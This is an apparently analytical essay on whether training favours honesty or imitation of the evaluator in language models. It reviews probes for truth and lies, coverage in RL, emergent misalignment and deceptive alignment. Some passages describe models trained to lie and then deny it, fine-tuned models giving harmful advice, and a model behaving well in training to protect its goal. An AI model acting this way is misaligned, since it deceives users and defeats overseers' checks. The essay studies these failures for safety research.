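Truth also takes several layers to compute. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). From layer 4 of the Llama model, a probe could separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones almost perfectly. When they applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, the AUROC was about 0, meaning that false statements almost always scored as more true than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both negated and non-negated statements.

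The truth of a statement that may contain the word "not" is the product of two bits, one for the claim inside it and one for whether it is negated. It is therefore a two-bit parity in the features of a language model's early layers. In the features of the middle layers it has degree 1, which makes it a direct example of a parity becoming a single feature inside a language model.

The process has limits. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. If each city is equally likely to be in Germany or not, the statement's truth value has an average sensitivity of 3.125 out of a possible 5. A probe trained on the two-city version, which needs no real counting, reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Performance declined similarly in arithmetic,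 where probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

So the assumption that one $t$ covers every question is false for these models, at least for any $t$ that a simple probe can find. But a score of 0.82 is far above chance, so the models partly compute the answer in a form that a probe can read. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token of each prompt, so larger models or other positions might give cleaner results.

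### When other products are features too

A model may already compute parities that it doesn't need. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes a test on Llama 2 13B in which half of a set of statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". A probe predicted almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the "Alice:" label and the word "not", though a model has no obvious reason to compute this two-bit parity. A commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their combination, so the effect may vary between models.

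If models routinely represent such products, $tc$ and $bc$ may also be features, and conditional deceit would then have degree 1, like honesty. This argument can't make every parity easy, because a hundred features have about $10^{30}$ possible products, far more than a network can represent along separate directions. Commenters on the post also expect products of three or more features to be much weaker or absent.

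The post also explains why training on cases where two features agree can give a mixture of them. In the present example, suppose the training questions are ones where the evaluator is always right, so that $t = b$. Let the activations contain $t$ with strength $s_t$ and $b$ with strength $s_b$ on separate directions, and train only the weights that read them. If those weights start at zero, gradient descent increases each in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the output is proportional to

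$$s_t^2\, t + s_b^2\, b$$

When the evaluator is mistaken, $t$ and $b$ have opposite signs and the stronger feature determines the answer. If $s_t = 1.2$ and $s_b = 1$, the terms have sizes 1.44 and 1, so the model answers honestly, whereas it imitates the evaluator if the strengths are reversed. In this simple model, where both policies have degree 1, the outcome depends on how strongly the network represents each feature, which the parity theorems don't cover.

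### Truth against what the evaluator believes

Models seem to represent other people's beliefs separately from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) studied stories in which a character believes something false. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on two models of about 7 billion parameters could read the character's belief, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on tests about beliefs. The models represented the all-knowing reader's view fairly stably, but their representation of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. This is mild evidence that $t$ is the more dependable feature, though a character in a story is a much simpler case than the evaluator in training.

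Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of $t$ against $b$ in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding that the user was an expert who believed a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its original one.

Probes trained on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, transferred well among those five, but their AUROC on the flattering answers was only about 0.55. This is a serious problem for the assumption of a single $t$, because a truth feature is most useful for honesty training when what the model represents as true differs from what the evaluator believes.

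But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, it worked well on every kind, including flattery. So one direction covered all of them, and the narrower probes had missed it. Finding it required labelled examples of flattery, which are distinguishing cases. With enough of them, fine-tuning might find the same direction, but the probe results don't show that it would.

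A model also may not use a feature that we can read from its activations. In a smaller Llama model, pushing the activations along the general truth direction made correct answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, while most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made them slightly more likely. An honest policy may therefore have to connect several narrower features to the output. Their weighted sum still has degree 1, but each feature might need its own training examples.

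Training after pretraining appears to make a model's representations of truth and flattery less alike. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattery in the pretrained versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models flatter more. Developers therefore can't assume that a truth feature from pretraining will stay the same when they train the model to please people.

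### Whether models represent their own lies

A model might have a feature for its own dishonesty even if it has no universal feature for truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tested probes on ten sets of deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, concludes that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. If such a feature exists, honesty training could work by suppressing it.

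Many high scores in this area come from easy tests. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history perfectly separated lies from honest answers in geography and science, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned the form of the prompt that asked for lies. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but they collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the probes' training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98.

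Kumar also found that a single direction captured only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions consistently recovered the signal. This rules out the simplest account, in which one direction encodes honesty, but it is not evidence of parity. In a parity of five random bits, no single bit gives any information about the answer, and every weighted sum of the bits has zero correlation with it.

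The hardest tests use models trained to lie rather than prompted to. Such a model may come to believe the false statement or recite it by reflex, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) dealt with this in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models whose written reasoning showed the belief they were hiding. One model assumed that the user was a woman and chose feminine endings when translating into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender.

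They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so that guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probe, trained on instructed honesty and deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe, applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

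All of these detectors did better at catching prompted lies on more capable models, but they lost most of their ability to detect trained lies. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. The existing probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but that figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues fixed an error in how the code set the threshold.

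The existing probe did not fail on trained lies as completely as the table suggests. Its AUROC dropped from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models whose developers had trained them to censor certain subjects. Probes detected these models' untruthful answers effectively and with little compute, and asking the same model to classify its answer also worked well.

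These results don't show the universal honesty feature an optimist would hope for, but they don't show that honesty is structured like a parity, as a pessimist might fear. A detector that works on one kind of lie and fails on another has learned something too narrow. If honesty were like a parity, even a probe for a single kind of lie would have no linear correlation to learn from, however many examples it had.

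### How simple reward-following is

The same questions apply to reward-following. If a network already has a feature $r$ for the answer that will score best, reward-following has degree 1. For some tasks, $r$ is probably simpler than the intended behaviour. For example, a model can check whether its code passes the visible tests by running them, but judging whether the code does what the user needs may be much harder.

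In other tasks, $r$ depends on who is judging. Suppose there are four possible evaluators with beliefs $b_1$ to $b_4$, and two bits $c_1$ and $c_2$ indicate which of them will score the answer. The best-scoring policy is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} b_j \cdot \frac{1 \pm c_1}{2} \cdot \frac{1 \pm c_2}{2}$$

with the signs chosen so that only the right evaluator's term survives. It has degree 3 and an average sensitivity of 2. With 1,024 evaluators and ten bits to identify them, the degree is 11 but the average sensitivity is only 6, and the leap is still 1 because each $b_j$ also appears alone.

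A detailed model of many evaluators is therefore not like parity, but it can still be slow to learn because each term has a coefficient of only 1/1,024. A learner would need roughly a million examples to distinguish any one term from noise. A real model would share knowledge between evaluators instead of learning each separately, which would make learning much faster. But according to the survey of language-model agents, models that predict other people's mental states in words don't always act in line with those predictions, so having $b$ as a feature may not be enough for a model to exploit it.

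Honesty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who is judging. It needs a usable $t$ for every subject, whereas reward-following needs a usable prediction of the score for every evaluator. Either requirement could be harder, depending on the task.

### What would show that part of honesty is like parity

Some honest reports might involve a parity. Suppose a model does a calculation and may lose a minus sign at any of ten steps. The sign of the result is right if the model lost an even number of them, so a report on whether the sign is right is a parity of ten bits. But if such errors are rare, finding one is already good evidence that the sign is wrong, which makes the problem much easier than a parity of bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model could also report each error separately, which would be just as honest and involve no parity.

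To show that a kind of honesty is hard in the way parity is, researchers would first need questions the model can demonstrably work out, for instance by reasoning in writing. They would then identify the internal features that determine the honest answer and change them one at a time. If the structure is like parity's, each change should flip the answer regardless of the other features' values, and a predictor missing any one feature should do no better than chance. Training on correct final answers should also stall until the intermediate products are supplied.

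Counting and multi-step arithmetic are natural places to look for parity-like structure, since truth probes do worst there. The AUROC of 0.82 on five-city counting is evidence against a pure parity in that case. Even clear evidence of parity-like structure would support the pessimist only if predicting the evaluator's answers were easier than answering the same questions honestly, which is doubtful if the evaluator can count the cities too.

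## Whether results for untrained networks carry over to fine-tuned language models

The theorems about parity, staircases and shortcuts describe networks that start with random weights. Developers who want honest language models start with networks pretrained on vast amounts of text, so the theorems don't automatically apply. Pretraining removes some of the obstacles to learning both honesty and imitation.

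### What the theorems assume

Each theorem relies on some of these assumptions, and fine-tuning breaks all of them to some degree.

| Assumption | Results that use it | What changes in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The starting weights are random and favour no input over another | Hardness of parity | Pretraining has shaped the weights, which treat different words very differently |
| The inputs are independent, evenly balanced bits | Most results on parity and staircases | Words depend on one another, and some are far more common than others |
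| One target function produces every label | Parity and staircase theorems | Several policies fit the data, and some labels are wrong |
| The network has two layers, or trains one layer at a time | Many proofs that a network can learn something | The model has many layers, which train together |
| The learner receives a label for every input | Nearly all of them | In reinforcement learning, the model only gets scores for answers it produced |

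The hardness proofs depend most on the random starting weights. With such weights, shuffling the inputs makes no difference to training. The symmetry argument for parity relies on this, and *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà) extends that argument to many other functions.

When the inputs are uniformly random bits, a fully connected network can efficiently learn to predict a function even slightly better than always answering 0 only if the function contains a product of very few bits, or of nearly all of them, with a large enough coefficient. Adding layers doesn't change this.

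Another of their examples shows how much depends on the starting weights. The target is the remainder when the sum of all the bits is divided by 8. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fully connected network whose starting weights are drawn from a bell curve can't learn this function from noisy labels in polynomial time. But a network that happened to compute the function already would have zero error before training began.

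A pretrained model doesn't have this symmetry. Swapping the words "not" and "Paris" throughout its input would change its behaviour considerably. The hardness proof therefore doesn't apply to it, though the function may still be hard to learn if the pretrained weights don't bias training towards it.

### Learning from features that already exist

By the earlier estimate, finding ten hidden bits among a hundred takes roughly 17 trillion examples. Suppose instead that a pretrained network contains 1,000 uncorrelated features, one of which is the honest answer, and that fine-tuning adjusts only the weights on these features. If those weights start at zero, training first moves each one in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. Over $B$ examples, this average is 1 for the honest feature and random noise with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{B}$ for any other.

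After 100 examples, the typical stray pull is 0.1 and the largest of the 999 is only about 0.33, so the honest feature already stands out. We therefore can't apply a step count from a parity theorem to a pretrained model without knowing which features the model has. The probe experiments suggest that a usable truth feature exists for some kinds of question but not others.

Existing features also make the imitation easier to learn. Suppose another feature represents what the evaluator believes and matches the label in 95% of the examples. The pull on its weight is 0.9, almost as strong as the pull towards honesty, so the model starts using both features at about the same time. Pretraining has removed the long delay before honesty appears, but the model still has to stop relying on the evaluator's beliefs.

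### Behaviour the model never tries

In reinforcement learning, a behaviour has to occur before training can reward it. If a model starts with a 1 in 100 chance of answering honestly, a thousand attempts will contain about ten honest answers. If the chance is 1 in a billion, they will almost certainly contain none. This starting probability is the behaviour's *coverage*.

Training can still strongly reinforce rare behaviour when it occurs. With 16 answers per question and a coverage of 1 in 100, about 15% of groups contain at least one honest answer. If a group has exactly one honest answer and only that answer earns a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. But with a coverage of 1 in a billion, only about one group in 60 million contains an honest answer.

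Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that coverage limits how fast this kind of training can work. They consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model and $\pi^*$ the best policy under this trade-off. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer:

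$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ an answer. Roughly speaking, $C$ is the number of answers a developer has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. They prove that any algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it may need on the order of

$$\min\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards, unless it scores a large share of all possible answers.

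In the proof, one high-reward answer is hidden among many others. An algorithm can keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears, which takes about $C$ attempts. Or it can try different weight settings until one makes the answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable weights.

Their framework also shows how coverage combines with the evaluator's scores. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Comparing honesty with imitation, the rescaling cancels:

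$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{honest})}{\pi^*(\text{imitation})} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{imitation})}\; e^{(R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{imitation}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of answering honestly and a 50% chance of imitating, and let $\beta = 0.1$. If honesty scores 0.5 more than imitation, the odds of honesty to imitation rise from 1:50 to about 3:1. If the two score the same, the odds stay at 1:50. If honesty starts at 1 in a billion, even a score advantage of 1 leaves more than 20,000 imitations for every honest answer. These figures describe the policy that maximises the training objective, which training may not reach in the time available.

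Learning takes more computation when coverage is poor, but it doesn't necessarily take more human judgement. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that samples many answers from the model and collects scores only for those that differ enough from earlier ones. The number of scores it needs doesn't grow with $C$. This could matter for honesty, because evaluating an answer carefully takes far more work than sampling one.

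They also show that exploring an answer step by step can help a great deal. If an answer requires ten choices and the model makes each one correctly one time in eight, the whole answer is right about once in a billion attempts. Under further assumptions about the model, an algorithm that explores each step separately depends on the model's coverage of single steps rather than whole answers. Complete successes on all-or-nothing tasks are therefore still too rare to reward after pretraining, and intermediate steps are still a way to make these tasks easier.

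These theorems cover a simplified model in which only the final layer's weights change. Their limit also applies only to samples drawn from the model itself, so a developer can avoid it by writing honest answers by hand and fine-tuning the model to repeat them, but only for questions the developer can answer.

### Where coverage comes from

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage. They analyse "Best-of-N", a method that draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. To measure coverage, they compare the model $\hat\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi$ that behaves well:

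$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $y$ is an answer from the reference policy. This is the share of good answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a low value is better. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is *thought* to be necessary.

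A model that predicts text better can have worse coverage. Suppose the reference policy is always honest. Model A gives the honest answer a probability of 1/10 on nine questions in ten, but only 1/50,000 on the rest. Model B gives it 1/30 on every question. Model A has the lower average loss (3.15 against 3.40). But with 100 attempts per question and a judge who recognises honest answers, model A gets 90% of the questions right and model B gets about 97%. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models' average prediction kept improving, but their coverage sometimes got worse.

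Their main theorems are more encouraging, because they show that predicting the next word tends to produce good coverage of whatever the training text contains. But Chen and colleagues see little hope of covering a task that the text doesn't cover. Text on the internet contains many examples of people honestly reporting what they know, and almost none of an AI system reporting something that no person knows, such as the merger in Christiano's example. A model may generalise from the first kind of report to the second, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

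### Learning parity from a few worked solutions

A parity that is hopeless to learn from final answers can become easy when pretraining includes a few worked solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to compute the product of all the bits in a string, usually 50 of them. In a share $p$ of the training examples, the string came with a long answer listing every intermediate product:

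$$x_1,\quad x_1x_2,\quad x_1x_2x_3,\quad \dots,\quad x_1x_2\cdots x_{50}$$

The other examples gave only the final product.

When three quarters of the examples had long answers, the transformers soon learned the task by predicting the next symbol. When only a quarter did, transformers that always chose the most probable symbol still performed at chance after nearly 13 million examples. When they instead chose symbols at random according to their probabilities, about 62.5% of their answers were right. They had learned to write a correct long answer 25% of the time and a short guess the other 75%, and half of the guesses were right.

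The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning and, in most runs, rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy when the model always chose the most probable symbol rose from chance to 100% within a few rounds, and typical answers grew from one symbol to 50. The training needed only a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pretraining.

The calculation is simplest for an algorithm that keeps the model's correct answers and trains the model to repeat them. Long answers are always right, so all of them survive, while only half of the short guesses do. The share of long answers becomes

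$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac12(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. Starting from 25%, the share is 40% after one round. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to reach 39%.

The model's most probable output becomes correct before long answers are in the majority. Its most probable first symbol is always $x_1$, because every long answer and half of the short ones start with it. After writing $x_1$, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. Once $p$ passes one third, continuing is more probable than stopping, and the model then writes the full solution. The transformers changed their behaviour at about the same threshold.

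Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler model of linear predictors, with a reward that checks the whole answer. The proof holds even if worked solutions become rarer as the strings get longer, as long as they don't become exponentially rare. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. But each round needs enough samples to contain some worked solutions, so a share of 1 in a billion would still be impractical.

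Similar patterns appeared in more realistic tasks. Small transformers learning to multiply five-digit numbers went from almost no correct answers to 100%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on school maths problems, only 5% of which had worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model that had seen worked solutions for all of them.

This is good evidence against applying parity theorems directly, since the task was a parity. But the method succeeded because working through the problem scored better than guessing. In general, if an evaluator accepts a share $a_h$ of honest answers and $a_i$ of imitations, each round multiplies the odds of honesty by $a_h/a_i$. The ratio for worked solutions and guesses was 1/0.5 = 2. If the evaluator accepts 80% of honest answers and 95% of imitations, the ratio is 0.84, and ten rounds reduce the chance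 of honesty from 50% to about 15%. If it accepts both equally often, the odds don't change.

The training data also contained complete, correct solutions to the task that the researchers later rewarded. Optimism about honesty depends on pretraining text containing similar examples of honest behaviour. It probably contains examples of people admitting ordinary mistakes, since people often do this in writing, but it is much less likely to contain explanations of a subtle form of tampering that no person has ever noticed.

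### Which of two features a pretrained model uses

Even if a model has a feature for the intended answer, fine-tuning may teach it to rely on a different one. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning versions of RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained the word "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different labels, to see which rule each model had learned.

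Models trained on relatively little text could already represent the grammatical features but usually relied on the superficial ones. Only the standard RoBERTa model, trained on about 30 billion words, consistently relied on the grammatical features. A model can therefore represent a feature long before it consistently relies on it. The same could be true of honesty, so we can't infer from a successful truth probe whether fine-tuning will produce a truthful model.

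Lovering and colleagues reported in 2021 that two measurements help predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use: how easily a probe can extract each feature before fine-tuning, and how strongly the fine-tuning examples support it. If the intended feature is harder to extract than the shortcut, the developer needs more examples that distinguish the two. These studies used classification tasks and much smaller models than today's, but they replace the degree of a function in raw inputs with something researchers can measure in a pretrained network.

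### Why fine-tuning can find a broader policy than the data require

More recent experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first example, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advice that users electrocute themselves.

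Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why training finds a general policy of behaving badly instead of a narrow one that would also fit the data. They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Getting the model to misbehave only on medical questions was surprisingly difficult. Adding good advice from other areas to the training data didn't work well. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned, and with less, it didn't properly learn either the narrow or the general misbehaviour. A penalty for answering non-medical questions differently from the original model did work. With it, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general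 test questions.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions, using three kinds of small trainable addition to a frozen model. They measured *efficiency* by scaling each addition up or down and recording the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller weights, and its loss was also lower when each solution was at its best scale. To measure *stability*, they mixed random noise into the weights, and the narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level. When they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became generally misaligned again.

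The general solution therefore fitted the medical data slightly better than the narrow one, although both gave bad medical advice. One proposed explanation is that a narrow policy has to distinguish medical questions from others, and rare mistakes greatly increase the training loss. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected word a probability of 0.9 in 98% of cases but only 0.001 in the 2% where it misclassifies the question. Its average loss is about 0.24. A general model that always gives the expected word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22, so training favours it even though its probability is lower in 98% of cases. Real models may misclassify medical questions less often than this, since they are usually good at recognising them.

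The result seems mildly encouraging about conditional deceit, in which a model is honest only when someone will check, because this may likewise be less efficient than always telling the truth. It gives no such reason to expect honesty over always saying what the evaluator believes, since neither depends on whether someone will check. The experiments also show that a model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn much broader behaviour than the examples require. If an evaluator rewards flattery on one subject, the model may learn to flatter on every subject.

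### How solid the evidence is

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would avoid the general solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in different patterns. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. The differences were small, and shrank as they collected more test answers.

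This fits the idea that training tends strongly towards the general solution, but the search covered only one model and one data set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have ended up in the same region of weights. They also found that the model's internal activations before fine-tuning explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions in how harmless its answers were afterwards. So the starting point matters, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly builds on what the model has already learned, but the fine-tuning data matter too.

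Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to be enough to restore the model's behaviour, and it then stayed well behaved through another phase of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the next bad phase, so its apparent resistance had depended on this superficial difference.

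Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and don't dispute that it is real. They didn't compare the efficiency or stability of narrow and general solutions, so their results don't contradict the work that did. They do show how easily a developer could mistake the effect of answer length for a lasting change in a model's values. The same mistake could happen with honesty training if honest answers tend to be longer or contain more caveats.

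According to Domingues and colleagues, the measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. A figure such as 40% is therefore hard to compare across experiments, and "generally misaligned" may describe several different policies.

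Their controls support the basic finding. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning as such was not the cause. But they trained each model only once on each data set, and Domingues and colleagues say the reason for the broad generalisation is still contested. Some researchers attribute it to a harmful "persona" the model learned in pretraining, others to the intentions that the data imply, and others to the training process.

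### What still holds after pretraining

One part of the theory applies to any starting weights, pretrained or not. If honesty and imitation get equal scores, the scores don't push training towards either one.

Exact ties may be uncommon in supervised fine-tuning, however, because the loss depends on the probability of every word. The narrow and general solutions both gave bad medical advice, but small differences in those probabilities were enough to favour one of them. Even an incidental detail, such as how confidently a model words its honest answers, could have a similar effect. Ties are more likely in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score. The behaviour that training finds then depends more on the model's starting tendencies and on what it learns from questions where the scores differ.

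The specific step counts don't carry over to fine-tuned language models, because the leap formula requires the number of inputs and the leap, and nobody knows either figure for honesty expressed in terms of a language model's features. Even the order in which a network learns two policies could change, since the model may have already learned most of what the more complicated policy requires during pretraining.

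Pretraining doesn't consistently favour honesty, because it trains a model to predict what people write. Suppose 95% of the texts that discuss some question give a popular but wrong answer. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data, as the transformers in the parity experiment did, starts with odds of 19 to 1 against the true answer. If a well-informed evaluator accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of popular ones, each round of keeping accepted answers multiplies the odds of truth by nine, so after two rounds true answers outnumber popular ones by about four to one. An evaluator who shares the popular belief shifts the odds towards the wrong answer just as fast.

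A 5% share of true answers gives reinforcement learning more than enough to reward, so on such questions the evaluator matters far more than the difficulty of learning. The merger is a harder case. The model can easily produce an outsider's guess because it learned how outsiders talk about companies in pretraining. To answer honestly, it also has to use what it has inferred about the executives' talks. If it never does so during training, there is no honest answer to reward, and if it does, an evaluator who doesn't know about the talks may mark the answer as wrong.

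## Whether slower to learn means less likely to be learned

Even if training finds the imitation first, the final model may not have it. A language model, for example, produces near-random text early in training and English later. The pessimist must also assume that training stops or stalls while the model still has the imitation.

Training stops when the developer runs out of money, time or patience, and stalls when the updates no longer move the model towards anything better. A very long plateau, like the one for a parity of ten hidden bits, has the same effect as a stall if no developer can train for long enough to get past it.

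*Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argues that training could stall once a model has a goal that only roughly matches the intended one. If the two goals agree in 99% of cases, correcting the model's goal brings 99% less benefit than it would have at the start. For example, a model trained to imitate what people say might learn to say things that people find reasonable, and the two goals rarely lead to different answers.

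A benefit that is 99% smaller might make learning a hundred times slower without stopping it. The post therefore relies on what else the model learns while its goal slowly improves. The model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. If it realises that behaving well in training will protect its current goal, it starts behaving well for that reason. Its remaining mistakes disappear, and so does the pressure to correct the goal. Slow learning matters here because it gives a rival policy with an equally good score time to appear. Whether the model then keeps that policy depends on how the evaluator scores the two policies.

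### When both policies always get the same score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Running right collected the coin every time, so the rewards did not push the agent towards a different policy.

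An early lead can even grow when two policies score the same. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that draws each answer from one of several fixed policies. Training changes only the share $w_i$ of answers that come from policy $i$. An adjustable number $\eta_i$ determines each share through the softmax formula, $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Following the gradient of the average reward then gives

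$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. If two policies have the same reward, the term in brackets is the same for both, but the more common policy has a larger $w_i$ and gets a bigger push. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that its lead over an equally good rival keeps growing as long as the mixture also contains a policy that scores worse.

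Suppose the imitation starts with 20% of the answers, honesty with 10%, and a policy that always fails with 70%. According to the equations, by the time failures have dropped to 1%, the imitation has about 92.5% and honesty about 6.5%. The imitation's lead has grown from 2:1 to 14:1, even though the evaluator scores the two equally. If their starting shares were swapped, honesty would end with the 14:1 lead.

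This effect depends on the training method. For example, training only on accepted answers leaves the odds between two equally acceptable policies unchanged on average. The softmax model also leaves out the possibility that the policies themselves improve.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds chance to the same equations by computing each update from a small sample of actions. Two equally good actions started with equal probabilities, but some runs ended up favouring one and some the other. In such a system, a few early samples can determine which policy a run ends with, because whichever action happens to come up more often at first gets more reinforcement and so becomes more common in later samples. Outcomes varied more between runs when batches were small and steps were large.

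Geodesic also simulates a model with an aligned motive, a misaligned one and an ineffective one. The aligned and misaligned motives produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The training curves look identical whichever of these two is more common at the start, so a developer watching the rewards could not tell which was becoming dominant. Geodesic stresses that toy models like these don't prove that language models behave the same way.

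### Grokking

Training sometimes replaces the first policy that fits the data with another that fits it equally well. The standard example is *grokking*. A small network learning an arithmetic task first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes, it arrives at an exact algorithm for the task. Both solutions give the right answers on the training examples, so the network changes without training on a case that distinguishes them.

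In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking by comparing the efficiency of memorising with that of the general algorithm. The algorithm takes longer to learn, but it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training often penalises large weights, so two solutions with the same accuracy can have different total losses. For example, if the squared weights summed to 100 for memorising and 40 for the algorithm at the same confidence, a penalty of 0.001 per unit would add 0.1 to the loss for memorising and 0.04 for the algorithm. Training can therefore keep moving the network towards the algorithm after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training data.

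Efficiency also seemed to matter for the models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which returned to general misalignment once nothing penalised it.

Grokking shows that the first successful policy isn't always final, but it doesn't show whether honesty would replace imitation. That depends on which is more efficient, and so partly on which can reuse more of what the model already computes. Grokking can also take far more training than the network needs to fit its data, and a developer fine-tuning a large model may stop long before it would occur.

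### When the evaluator correctly prefers the intended policy

If some training cases distinguish the two policies and the evaluator scores them correctly, honesty has the higher average reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in their model every policy with less than the best reward eventually loses its whole share, however common it was at the start. With two policies whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$, their equations imply that the log-odds of the better one grow at the rate

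$$2w(1-w)\,\Delta$$

where $w$ is its current share. The factor $w(1-w)$ is tiny when the better policy is rare, because the model hardly ever uses it and training has little chance to reinforce it.

With a gap of 0.1 and a step size of 1, a policy that starts at 1% needs about 540 steps to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 5,100. One that starts at one in a billion needs about five billion, which is another form of the poor coverage problem. A low initial probability doesn't change where this model ends up, but it can delay getting there for longer than any real training run lasts.

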